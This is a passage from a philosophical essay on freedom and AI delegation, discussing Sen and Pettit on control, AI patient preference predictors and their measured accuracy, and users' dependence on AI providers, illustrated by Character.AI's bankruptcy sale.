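Sen answered in 1993 that athleticism "was never intended". He regards active choice as an important part of living freely, but only one part, since other people's actions can greatly extend what a person is able to do. He had already used street crime as an example in the 1983 paper. He does not want to be mugged, and the police serve his liberty by preventing it, even though they are the ones in control. This answers the charge of athleticism but leaves Sen more exposed to the other charge. Begon quotes him as accepting that someone's freedom can grow when something she values happens, even if she had nothing to do with it. Begon agrees with Cohen that this is counterintuitive.

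Pettit's idea of decisive preference avoids both objections. It is not athletic, because it doesn't require the person to do anything, and it excludes wishes that come true by accident. Pettit does not try to show that Sen always observed this distinction, but he argues that citizens' preference can be decisive in the police example. The police prevent street crime because citizens in general want them to, and if the police stopped answering to that preference, citizens would force them to change.

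That is an instance of what Pettit calls virtual control. Under active control, the person's preference guides what the delegate does, for example through her instructions. Under virtual control, the delegate may act from quite different motives, but the person lets the arrangement continue only because it gives her what she prefers, and she would review and change it if it stopped doing so. Pettit's later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* treats the distinction between active and virtual control as separate from the one between direct and indirect control.

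Virtual control suits Nadia well, because she hired the agent to avoid thinking about each trade. It does not help the unconscious patient, who cannot review anything and whose freedom depends entirely on the doctors following what she said earlier. Nadia can step in, but only if she can tell that something has gone wrong. If John brings Sarah the wrong groceries, she sees it when she opens the bag. But someone who knows little about investment may be unable to tell whether two years of poor returns came from a bad agent or a bad market. She would then leave the agent in place whether or not it was serving her, so her preference would no longer control anything.

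The police example also works only if the citizen wants what citizens generally want, an assumption Pettit states. Hardly anyone wants to be mugged, so other people's preferences support each person's own. Pettit calls the freedom people enjoy this way modest and collective. This limit matters for commercial agents. If a bank corrects its agent only when many customers complain, Nadia can rely on them to object to high fees but not to tobacco shares.

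### A defence of participation

Begon answers Cohen differently, accepting his claim that freedom requires control but denying that this makes the capability approach too athletic. As a guide to public policy, the approach is meant to treat people as agents who form and pursue their own aims, and to avoid paternalism, rather than to increase well-being by any available means. So a government has reason to make sure that people take part in producing the benefits they receive, even though they can also benefit from things they had no part in bringing about.

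On this view, a government should consult the people who live in a district before it eradicates malaria there. No individual can have sole control of a shared environment, so Begon gives the decision to the group, through democratic procedures. Begon compares this to sterilisation, which is acceptable when a person chooses it and wrong when a government imposes it to limit the population. Malaria is a difficult example for this view, because it is hard to imagine what the consultation would change. Begon's example of industrialising a landscape is more persuasive. Industrialisation may bring jobs that people badly need but end their way of living close to animals and plants. A planner who doesn't ask the inhabitants might still wrong them, even if the planner weighs these things exactly as they would.

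Begon's account can allow delegation because it uses "control" more broadly than Sen's does. Following Pettit, Begon counts a preference as being in control when it starts the causal sequence that determines the outcome, and says explicitly that the unconscious patient meets this test if others act on her preference because it is hers. However, Begon requires that the person be able to count on the help. On this view, a disabled woman who can go out because volunteers always turn up is less free than one whose servants have to obey her, and a footnote suggests that machines could do the servants' work.

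Begon also wants people to have a say in which options they can choose from. The argument concerns what governments owe their citizens, so it does not address whether Nadia should sign a private contract. It would apply to a state that wanted to assign AI agents to people who manage money badly. Even if every agent followed its user's preferences perfectly, Begon would want those people to help decide whether to set up the scheme and what the agents could do.

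### Effective power as one part of agency

Sen would not rely on effective power alone either. His Dewey Lectures treat well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. As Alkire explains, agency in Sen's sense is what a person can do in line with her conception of the good. It includes both effective power and control, and it can serve other people's good as well as her own, as Nadia's wish to help her brother does. Its goals can also be assessed, because she must have reason to value them.

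Alkire also notes that Sen values process, meaning how results come about and whether people take an active part in producing them. He wants development programmes to involve poor people in shaping their own lives rather than treat them as "passive recipients of the fruits of cunning development programs". A very good AI agent could be such a programme. It might give Nadia everything she would have chosen but leave her no part in the process. On Sen's full view, that is a loss of agency, even if the gain in effective power outweighs the loss.

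It would be hard to find out whether it did. Researchers have proposed more than thirty definitions of empowerment and hundreds of indicators, and Alkire finds that the measures used in development work mostly capture control and neglect effective power. A survey that asked Nadia who decides how her savings are invested would record a loss when she hired the agent, no matter how closely the agent followed her wishes.

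The most common measures of agency are cruder still, because they use assets such as literacy or land as a proxy. Alkire imagines two people with the same land and tools. One loves farming, and the other longs to play the guitar in the city but stays because his parents are old. An asset measure would rate their agency as equal. The balance of Nadia's account is also an asset measure. It shows what she has, but to learn whether she has more effective power, we would also need to know what she would have chosen.

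Effective power also brings responsibility. Gilardone (2016), in *Amartya Sen*, reads Sen's later work as treating capability as an effective power that carries obligations to others, and no longer only as a measure of personal advantage. If the agent's purchases count as exercises of Nadia's freedom because they follow from her preferences, she is answerable for them in a way she would not be for an uncle's gifts. If she takes credit for the good returns, she must also accept responsibility for the effects of the investments that produced them.

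### What an AI delegate would have to do

Like the doctors, an AI agent that gave Nadia effective power would take its aims from her and keep to them even when it estimated that her interests lay elsewhere. If she changed her mind, it would change what it bought, even if its designers thought the new choice foolish or the bank earned less from it. This is unusually easy to check with software, because someone could run the agent on a copy of her account with the opposite instructions and see whether the purchases changed to match. An agent that bought the same funds both times would not be giving her effective power, even if the funds performed well.

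The agent would also have to avoid steering her towards preferences that were easy for it to satisfy. Where she had left no instructions, it would have to ask her or estimate what she would choose, as prediction software is meant to do for patients who cannot be asked. Any safeguard against panic would, like the three-day delay, have to apply to every large order.

To have virtual control, Nadia needs reports she can understand and act on. A comparison with a cheap index fund would help her tell whether poor returns were due to the agent or the market. The agent must also be easy enough for her to stop or redirect.

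Sen's concern with active involvement also requires the agent to return certain questions to her. It can decide the timing of trades alone, but it should ask her from time to time whether she still wants to retire at sixty and how much of the money should go to her brother, even if it could predict her answers. An agent that met all these conditions would probably earn her somewhat less than one designed only to make her savings grow, because it would have to carry out her considered decisions even when they were mistakes.

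## Software that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose

Sen's patient had made her wishes known, so her doctors only had to follow them, but most patients leave no such instructions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. An ambulance crew revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

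In many countries S's relatives would have to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they think best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that her relatives and doctors ought to act on the answer. S's relatives could all accept the moral claim and still disagree about what S would decide. Several philosophers and doctors have proposed software to help answer the factual question.

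### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review from the year before. In each of the 16 studies reviewed, patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in imaginary situations where they could no longer decide. Their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers, and the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

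Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences with her did not make surrogates more accurate. Later evidence shows similar accuracy but is more mixed on whether discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies in which agreement rates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Two of them, from the 1990s, found that surrogates did better after talking with the patient or hearing her discuss her values. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know.

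These percentages can also overstate how well surrogates know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put four stroke scenarios to 200 patient-surrogate pairs. In one, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The usual way to correct for this is a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.18. The surrogates knew what people generally want but showed little knowledge of how their own relative's wishes differed.

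### Predicting from people like the patient

If relatives mostly rely on what people generally want, a computer with good survey data might predict a patient's choice as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule took no account of who the patient was. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both scores were higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar things such as comas and CPR.

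In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would ask large numbers of people what treatment they would want in various situations and record their age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then relate these characteristics to people's preferences. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the program would estimate how likely she was to want each treatment.

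Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this is strong evidence that he would too. For S, the program might find that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

Such a program will be wrong about patients whose wishes differ from those of similar patients, and it can also be wrong about whole groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on hospital records could therefore overestimate how many of these patients want to be resuscitated. Rid and Wendler's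 surveys would avoid some of this problem by asking people directly, although mistrustful people may answer surveys cautiously too.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version in 2024 that would use a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. Developers would fine-tune the model to reflect one patient by training it further on material by or about her, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. Ideally, the material would also include her answers to questions about imaginary medical situations, or a series of choices designed to show how she trades length of life against comfort. Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training.

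Once she had lost capacity, her doctors would describe the situation to the model. It would estimate which treatment she would prefer, how strong and how certain that preference was, and how she would want other people to reach the decision. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

The same group (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues) replied to its critics in April 2026 in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They imagine the model supporting a prediction with an email from 1990. In it, the patient told a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The patient's relatives could find the email and decide how much it should count. They should trust the email more than the model's explanation, since a language model can give a plausible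 reason that played no part in its prediction.

### Tests of accuracy

Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who will never be able to answer. Researchers therefore test software predictors the same way they test relatives, by comparing their predictions with the answers of people who can still say what they would want in a hypothetical situation. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype of their own predictor.

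The nearest thing to one came from two of their critics. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart stopped. They trained three conventional statistical models, not language models. The first used demographic data, the second used information likely to be in health records, and the third used richer data about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate.

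In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, the model predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A second paper by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys. The model predicted 75.5% of choices correctly when given one of the patient's earlier choices, and 80.0% when given five.

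Both tests used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from data on real patients. The results show that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern of preferences from a few examples, but not yet that it can predict what a real person would want. Four more examples improved the kidney predictions by less than five percentage points, so much of the model's success may have come from preferences that most patients share, as with the surrogates in the stroke study. Because the questions were different, GPT-4's score of 80% on kidneys doesn't show that it would predict choices better than a husband who scores 68% on CPR.

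Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study in which researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while surrogате accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets only 68% right.

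People's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably.

### Fifteen people and an AI proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) studied how people would feel about having such a system speak for them. Its 15 participants in Singapore were aged 41 to 68, and most had experienced serious illness themselves or in their families. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

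Each participant told an agent based on GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having weeks to live while relatives argued. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback. The researchers simulated training without changing the model by adding these answers to the agent's instructions for the next round.

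Participants agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites this figure as an early result. But the figure measures agreement after participants had read the agent's reasons. In nine of the 65 cases the participant had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched prior choices in 56 of the 75 cases, or about 75%. In those nine cases, the reasons may have helped people see what they really valued, or may simply have persuaded them.

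The participants had four different roles in mind for the agent:

- a decision aid that asks questions and helps a person work out what matters to her;
- an educational tool for rehearsing hard situations, or for starting a conversation with elderly parents;
- a legal proxy that defends her wishes when she cannot;
- a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval.

The agent would have real authority only as a legal proxy. One woman preferred this to relying on her doctors, who she thought would have to attempt CPR, or on relatives who might want her to live "no matter what". Another participant called withdrawing life support "a very painful decision" that the agent could not make, although he had agreed with the agent in four of five scenarios. A third trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a person to witness the process. Sim and colleagues favour a middle course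 in which the agent acts as an advocate, presenting the patient's wishes and earlier reasoning to the people who decide.

### Does a correct prediction respect the patient's autonomy?

An obvious objection is that even an accurate prediction is not a choice. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, connects this objection to two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy is sovereignty, meaning that patients make their own decisions, prediction does not serve it, because the patient still does not weigh the options or decide. If autonomy is authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences, better predictions can serve it. The survey adds that on the first view a relative's substituted judgement is just as pointless. So the objection is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the relative's guess to the computer's.

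In a defence of the original predictor, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler similarly argue that nobody can disrespect a patient's power to run her own life once she has lost it. Her treatment can still fit her values or fail to, and an accurate predictor makes it more likely to fit.

Critics also object that population data leave out the patient's own reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that factors that reflect the patient's values should guide the decision, and that her race, age or income do not necessarily reflect them. The philosopher Stephen John imagines Jane, an elderly and devout Catholic who sees her religion, but not her age, as a reason to choose one treatment over another. A population predictor would use both. Jardas and colleagues reply that it would use them only as evidence of what she would choose. Being born in the Midwest may predict that someone will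 refuse aggressive treatment, even though nobody refuses it for that reason.

This reply shows that the predictor need not misrepresent Jane's reasons, but a population predictor still fails Sen's test for effective power, which requires that a person get what she wants because she wants it. If S had wanted the opposite of what most women like her want, her age and background would have been the same, and so would the prediction. The personalised predictor is more likely to pass, since a woman with different wishes would probably have written different emails, and this is a good reason to prefer it even if it proves no more accurate.

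Starke and Jox set a stricter standard, under which respecting a patient means understanding her reasoning, which requires knowing her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply that we do not expect this of relatives. If a man reports that his wife said last week she would refuse a ventilator, doctors will take this seriously even if he has no idea why she said it.

Finally, patients may care how others work out their wishes. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, presents this as an objection that Jardas and colleagues had not explicitly discussed. Someone might hate having a program infer her wishes from her demographic group or her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude particular data, which answers the objection for anyone who considers the question before losing capacity.

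Jardas and colleagues discuss a patient, Tilquin, who did not want her place of birth to influence her treatment. Using it would raise the chance of correctly predicting her choice from 55% to 75%. They say her surrogate has to weigh her autonomy, which favours using her birthplace, against her wishes about how the decision is made. This view of autonomy seems too narrow. A woman who appoints her sister to decide for her, knowing that her husband would guess her preferences better, is governing her own life by that choice.

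Most patients seem to care more about the result than about their family's involvement. Only 21.8% still put that involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. In the largest survey that Jardas and colleagues cite, nearly 80% wanted doctors to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But few wanted to delegate the decision to the software outright. While 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it regardless.

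Relatives feel much the same. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but they wanted to decide for themselves how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Bioethics Today), Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warn that a very accurate predictor might come to bind relatives and doctors, morally or even legally, without anyone having meant to give it that authority. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies to keep people responsible for the decision.

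### Why incapacity makes the difference

The argument for delegation depends on comparing an AI's decisions with those a person would make herself. S cannot make any, so someone else will decide about her feeding either way. Software takes no control away from her, and she has no decision-making skill to lose through lack of practice. It only has to predict her choice better than relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time. The case is stronger for a patient with no relatives or friends, whose doctors might otherwise know nothing about her wishes.

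These advantages disappear when a person can decide. A prediction is correct if it matches what she would choose, and we can find that out by asking her. A perfect predictor would only repeat her answer, and an imperfect one would be wrong whenever it disagreed with her. Jardas and colleagues imagine a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by guessing your treatment preferences. Most people would want the spouse to use whatever method worked best. This supports using a predictor for S, but not for someone who can speak for herself, since no guess is needed.

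A defender of delegation could reply that the software should predict what fits a person's values, not what she would choose. Earp and colleagues accept this aim for incapacitated patients. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug that she otherwise had every reason to want. By this standard, the software's prediction could be better than the choice she would have made. However, if a patient has capacity, her refusal stands even if she refuses out of fear. A prediction that matched her values better than her own choice did could give her a reason to reconsider, but it would not entitle her doctors to inject her. Nadia's panic is similar to the fear of needles, but she can decide on a calm day what the agent should do about it.

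People also change their minds while deciding, as the Singapore participants may have done in those nine cases. Predictions from a model trained on someone's old emails could reflect views that she would have dropped after thinking about them. This matters a great deal for patients who cannot decide alone but could with the help that supported decision-making aims to provide, and less for S, who can no longer reconsider.

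For people with capacity, the same software makes more sense as decision support. Jardas and colleagues suggest that people check its predictions about them and record any disagreement in an advance directive. The National University of Singapore now describes its version as a "patient co-pilot" that shows people the trade-offs and inconsistencies in their preferences. S could have used a program like that to write the directive her family later needed.

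## Personal AI agents run by companies: dependence on the provider's goodwill

People who can decide for themselves may still want software that acts for them. Suppose Nadia likes her savings agent so much that she subscribes to another to run her daily life. It buys her groceries, books her travel, negotiates her phone contract and decides which messages she sees. It does what she wants, whatever that is, so by Sen's standard it gives her effective power. But the company that runs it can change the model, raise the price, favour shops that pay it, or close the service. It has done none of these things so far, and Nadia is content.

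On Pettit's view, she still lacks something that freedom requires. She is favour-dependent, since she gets her way only while the company allows it.

### The kindly master and the generous ruler

Pettit's argument extends the one about the prisoner who comes to prefer jail. In his example, a master keeps interfering in a servant's life because he dislikes her. If freedom required only that he let her have her way, she could free herself by winning him over with flattery, tolerating his moods or hiding what she was doing. He would then leave her alone, but Pettit finds it absurd to call this freedom, since the master could interfere again as soon as he changed his mind or she became careless.

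In Pettit's main example, an oil-rich ruler decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. He sets up food centres, hires foreign teachers, subsidises helicopter travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. He doesn't mind if people choose not to use these services. Pettit says these people have excellent prospects of living well but lack the capability to do so, however likely the ruler is to keep giving. Pettit then supposes that they can secure the benefits by fawning on the ruler's family and favourites. He thinks most of us would find that repellent, even if everyone were well fed.

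A company with millions of customers wouldn't notice if Nadia fawned on it, but the argument still applies to her because it concerns what the company could do, not how she feels about it. However, Qizilbash notes in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that Pettit's later book, *Just Freedom*, rules out only "inimical" dependence. If a grocer turns Nadia away, she can go to another shop. On a plausible reading, dependence becomes inimical when one party can deny her something important, she can't easily get it elsewhere, and she can't hold that party accountable. All three conditions come in degrees.

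### Sen's reply

Sen answered with three cases, which Qizilbash sets out. A woman with a disability can't leave her house without help. In the first case, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers always help, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she pays servants who have to obey her. The republican view identifies freedom with the absence of domination, so it counts her as unfree in the first two cases. Sen objects that this overlooks an important difference, because she can go out in the second case. He thinks freedom has several aspects, so he wants to keep both capability, which distinguishes the first case from the second, and republican freedom, which distinguishes the second from the third.

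Pettit argues that capability already includes non-domination, because a capability is a kind of freedom and no freedom can depend on someone else's goodwill. Sen instead treats the two as separate values, so a person can gain one without the other.

Qizilbash takes a position between them. If relying on volunteers damages the woman's self-respect, then she lacks a capability in the second case that she has in the third, and a capability theorist can say so without borrowing from republican theory. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes the social bases of self-respect and being treated as someone of equal worth. However, hardly anyone feels humiliated when software books a hotel, so a company could have great power over Nadia without hurting her self-respect. Qizilbash could reply that Nussbaum lists the social bases of self-respect, not the feeling. But that reply works only if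 being at a company's mercy removes those bases, and anyone who accepts that has come close to Pettit's view.

Nussbaum also regards unequal dependence as a normal part of life, especially in childhood, old age and illness. She wants justice to cover the people who provide care as well as those who receive it. But she warns that describing people as needing care can hide a failure to design public spaces they could use alone.

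Sen's distinction is more useful for judging an AI agent. Someone who could never manage her own paperwork moves from the first case to the second when she gets an agent, and she seems to have gained some freedom. Even on Sen's view, the argument for delegation is incomplete, because a gain in capability is not enough for a gain in autonomy if autonomy also requires independence, as Raz holds. On Pettit's view the argument fails at an earlier step, because the agent has improved only Nadia's prospects.

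### Republican critics of AI

Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican view to advertising and social media algorithms. It uses Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity, even if it never does. In one of Hamilton's examples, OpenAI did interfere, blocking Victor Miller's access after he used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton accepts that the decision may look reasonable but objects that a private company made it.

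Hamilton argues that users cannot easily leave, because avoiding data collection by companies like Google would mean almost giving up the internet, even for work. People who do leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms have influenced. Nadia could give up her agent fairly easily at present, because she could go back to booking her own trains. Leaving would be much harder if shops and public offices came to deal mainly with agents.

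Some of Hamilton's examples stretch the idea of domination too far. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted ads won't spoil the surprise, and Hamilton compares him to a slave flattering a master. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, but if adjusting to a nuisance counts as domination, then almost everyone is dominated almost all the time.

Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated decisions can reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion. They add that people must be able to contest the decisions, and that the algorithm must not simply transmit the will of its creators. If they are right, the company behind Nadia's agent can dominate her even though the agent itself can't.

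In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) writes mainly about sectors such as healthcare and public administration, and traces the power of AI developers to three sources. Developers make decisions that affect users, their systems are too opaque for anyone to hold the developers properly to account, and wider social structures make it hard for users to challenge them. A personal agent could involve all three. The company decides which shops the agent deals with, Nadia can't tell why it chose one hotel over another, and suing would cost her more than the hotel did. Maas argues that more explainable systems and voluntary consultation will not solve this, and that the alternative, "design for non-domination", also has to take account of law, politics and economic structures.

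### The sale of Character.AI

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view of freedom as non-interference, think another party's power matters only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Even on their view, Nadia should worry about her provider if companies often change or withdraw their services.

Character.AI did both. People use its platform to create chatbot characters and talk to them for entertainment, company or comfort. The characters don't shop or book anything, but users depend on the owner much as Nadia does. According to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), the company tried to cut its losses by simplifying its models and moving some of the work to cheaper infrastructure. It stopped developing its own base models and adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It introduced advertising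 in mid-2025 and charges for extra features in early 2026. It also limited how much people could use the service.

In November 2025 the company cut off everyone under 18, after at least three teenagers who had used its chatbots killed themselves. Hindustan Times' *Teens Are Saying Tearful Goodbyes to Their AI Companions* describes Olga López, a 13-year-old who tried to rally other users on Reddit. "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots," she said. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, thought he was doing the right thing for the next generation, and he may well have been. Overriding a child's wishes is also much easier to justify than overriding an adult's. But the company could have closed adults' accounts just as easily, and for worse reasons.

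Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and, as Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported, could have shut down if nobody had bought it. Users could export their data, but Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warned that they might not be able to import it into another chatbot, and that a saved copy might not preserve how a character behaved. One user had conversations going back about two years.

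The winning bidder was a company called Smirks and Pangs. International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that it was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. They pointed out that the proposed contract named no parent company or investors, and did not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy promises or requests to delete data. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* later identified the venture fund Octave as the buyer's backer.

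Character.AI says that the buyer will keep the platform running, that users will keep their accounts and chats, and that the sale will include no data from under-18s. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* suggests that the company stressed its treatment of children's data in response to the attorneys general. As of 5 December, a Delaware court still had to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

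If Pettit's ruler ran out of oil, his subjects would suffer from bad luck and not from his will, and the same is true of users when a company runs out of money. The sale is a clearer case of domination, because it gives a new owner power over people who didn't choose it. Some users had told the chatbots about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the company's privacy policy already allowed it to disclose chats in a sale, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported. A buyer could also use people's trust in their characters to influence what they do. The company could not act with complete impunity, though, because it needed a judge's approval and public officials argued against it on the users' behalf. Any control the users had over the sale came through those officials.

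### Unequal agents

The ruler's subjects all depended on him equally, but people who rely on AI agents will also differ in how good their agents are. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of difference: whether a person has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many she can run at once. A good agent reasons well, works fast, rarely fails and has access to useful tools and data. These advantages compound. Even people with identical agents may get different results, because some have better equipment or give better instructions.

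Agents also compete with one another. When Nadia's agent negotiates with the phone company's agent, a better deal for one side is usually a worse deal for the other. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which sophisticated agents consistently exploited weaker ones. So if the company's agent improved faster than Nadia's, her phone contracts could get worse even though her own agent improved every year.

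Sharp and colleagues warn that public services may come to be designed for agents, leaving people without them at a disadvantage. Nadia might then be able to do more with her agent than without it, but less than she could before anyone had one, which is a problem for the claim that AI increases people's ability. She would also find it harder to give up the agent and leave its provider, so inequality can deepen favour-dependence.

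Agents could also make people more equal by filling in forms, claiming benefits on people's behalf, comparing prices and spotting deceptive offers. Someone who has never been able to afford an accountant may gain more from a basic agent than someone who already employs one. Sharp and colleagues expect market forces both to reduce and to increase inequality. Companies want many customers, so they will probably offer basic agents cheaply, but they can reserve better planning, more tools and large numbers of agents for people who pay more.

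If agents do increase what people can achieve, who gets them becomes a question of justice. Sharp and colleagues compare agents to what John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever they want from life. But equal access would not end dependence. If a single company gave everyone the same excellent agent for free, all its users would depend on the company's goodwill, just as the ruler's subjects depend on the ruler's.

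### How far the remedies go

Pettit describes several ways a person's preferences can control what others do for her. For example, the others may fear that she will dismiss them, or rules may make them lose when she loses. The main remedies for dependence on AI providers work in similar ways.

**Switching providers.** If Nadia can leave easily, the company has a reason to keep serving her well. To leave easily, she must be able to take her instructions, her records and the preferences her agent has learned in a form that another agent can use, which Character.AI's export tool did not guarantee. The new agent also has to work with her bank and the shops she uses. Sharp and colleagues note that banks, cloud providers and software platforms can decide which agents may connect to their systems, and they propose open standards to prevent this. Switching would free Nadia from depending on any one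 company for routine tasks such as booking trains. It would help less if a user were attached to a particular character, or if every provider reserved the same right to change its service at will.

**Duties of loyalty.** Sharp and colleagues suggest giving agents a legally enforceable fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act only in the user's best interests. Nadia could then demand good service instead of receiving it as a favour. But a duty to serve her interests could allow an agent to overrule her, as the one that always buys shares would. To protect her freedom, the duty would have to require the agent to follow her considered instructions. It would also have to bind anyone who bought the company, as a lease in many countries binds the new owner of a building. Even then, she could enforce it only if she could detect a breach and afford to act on it, and it would not keep an insolvent company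 in business.

If Nadia downloads an open-weight model to her own computer, nobody else can alter or withdraw her copy. This protects her against withdrawal better than any other remedy. But she needs suitable hardware and the skill to set up the agent and keep it secure. As Sharp and colleagues observe, open weights replace one barrier to access with another. Her agent might also be weaker than the phone company's, and the shops could still refuse to deal with it. For most people, running a model locally would therefore be more useful as a fallback that makes the threat to leave a provider credible.

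Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which every citizen would be entitled to a certain level of AI assistance, perhaps from a government-run agent. That would protect people who can't pay. However, it would make them dependent on the state, and they would still rely on its goodwill unless the law guaranteed the service and let them challenge decisions to restrict it. A government that relied on a single supplier could also be unable to replace it.

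Oversight of private companies leaves users with the same provider but limits what it can do. Hamilton wants companies to explain their algorithms' recommendations and let users override them. He also wants international institutions, because national ones struggle to control multinational companies. The Character.AI sale supports his point. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), 55% of the app's downloads come from developing economies, but a court in Delaware will decide on the sale. A Kenyan official insisted that Kenya's law applies to foreign platforms too. Anita Gurumurthy, director of the Indian organisation IT for Change, said that Indian law should require companies to warn users before a transfer so that they can delete their data. Sharp and colleagues warn that stricter rules may lead companies to withdraw from small countries where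 compliance is too burdensome.

Combining these remedies would protect Nadia better than any one of them alone. If she could move to another provider, enforce a duty of loyalty and fall back on a local model, she would still depend on companies, but no company could treat her as it pleased.

### Dependence on human professionals

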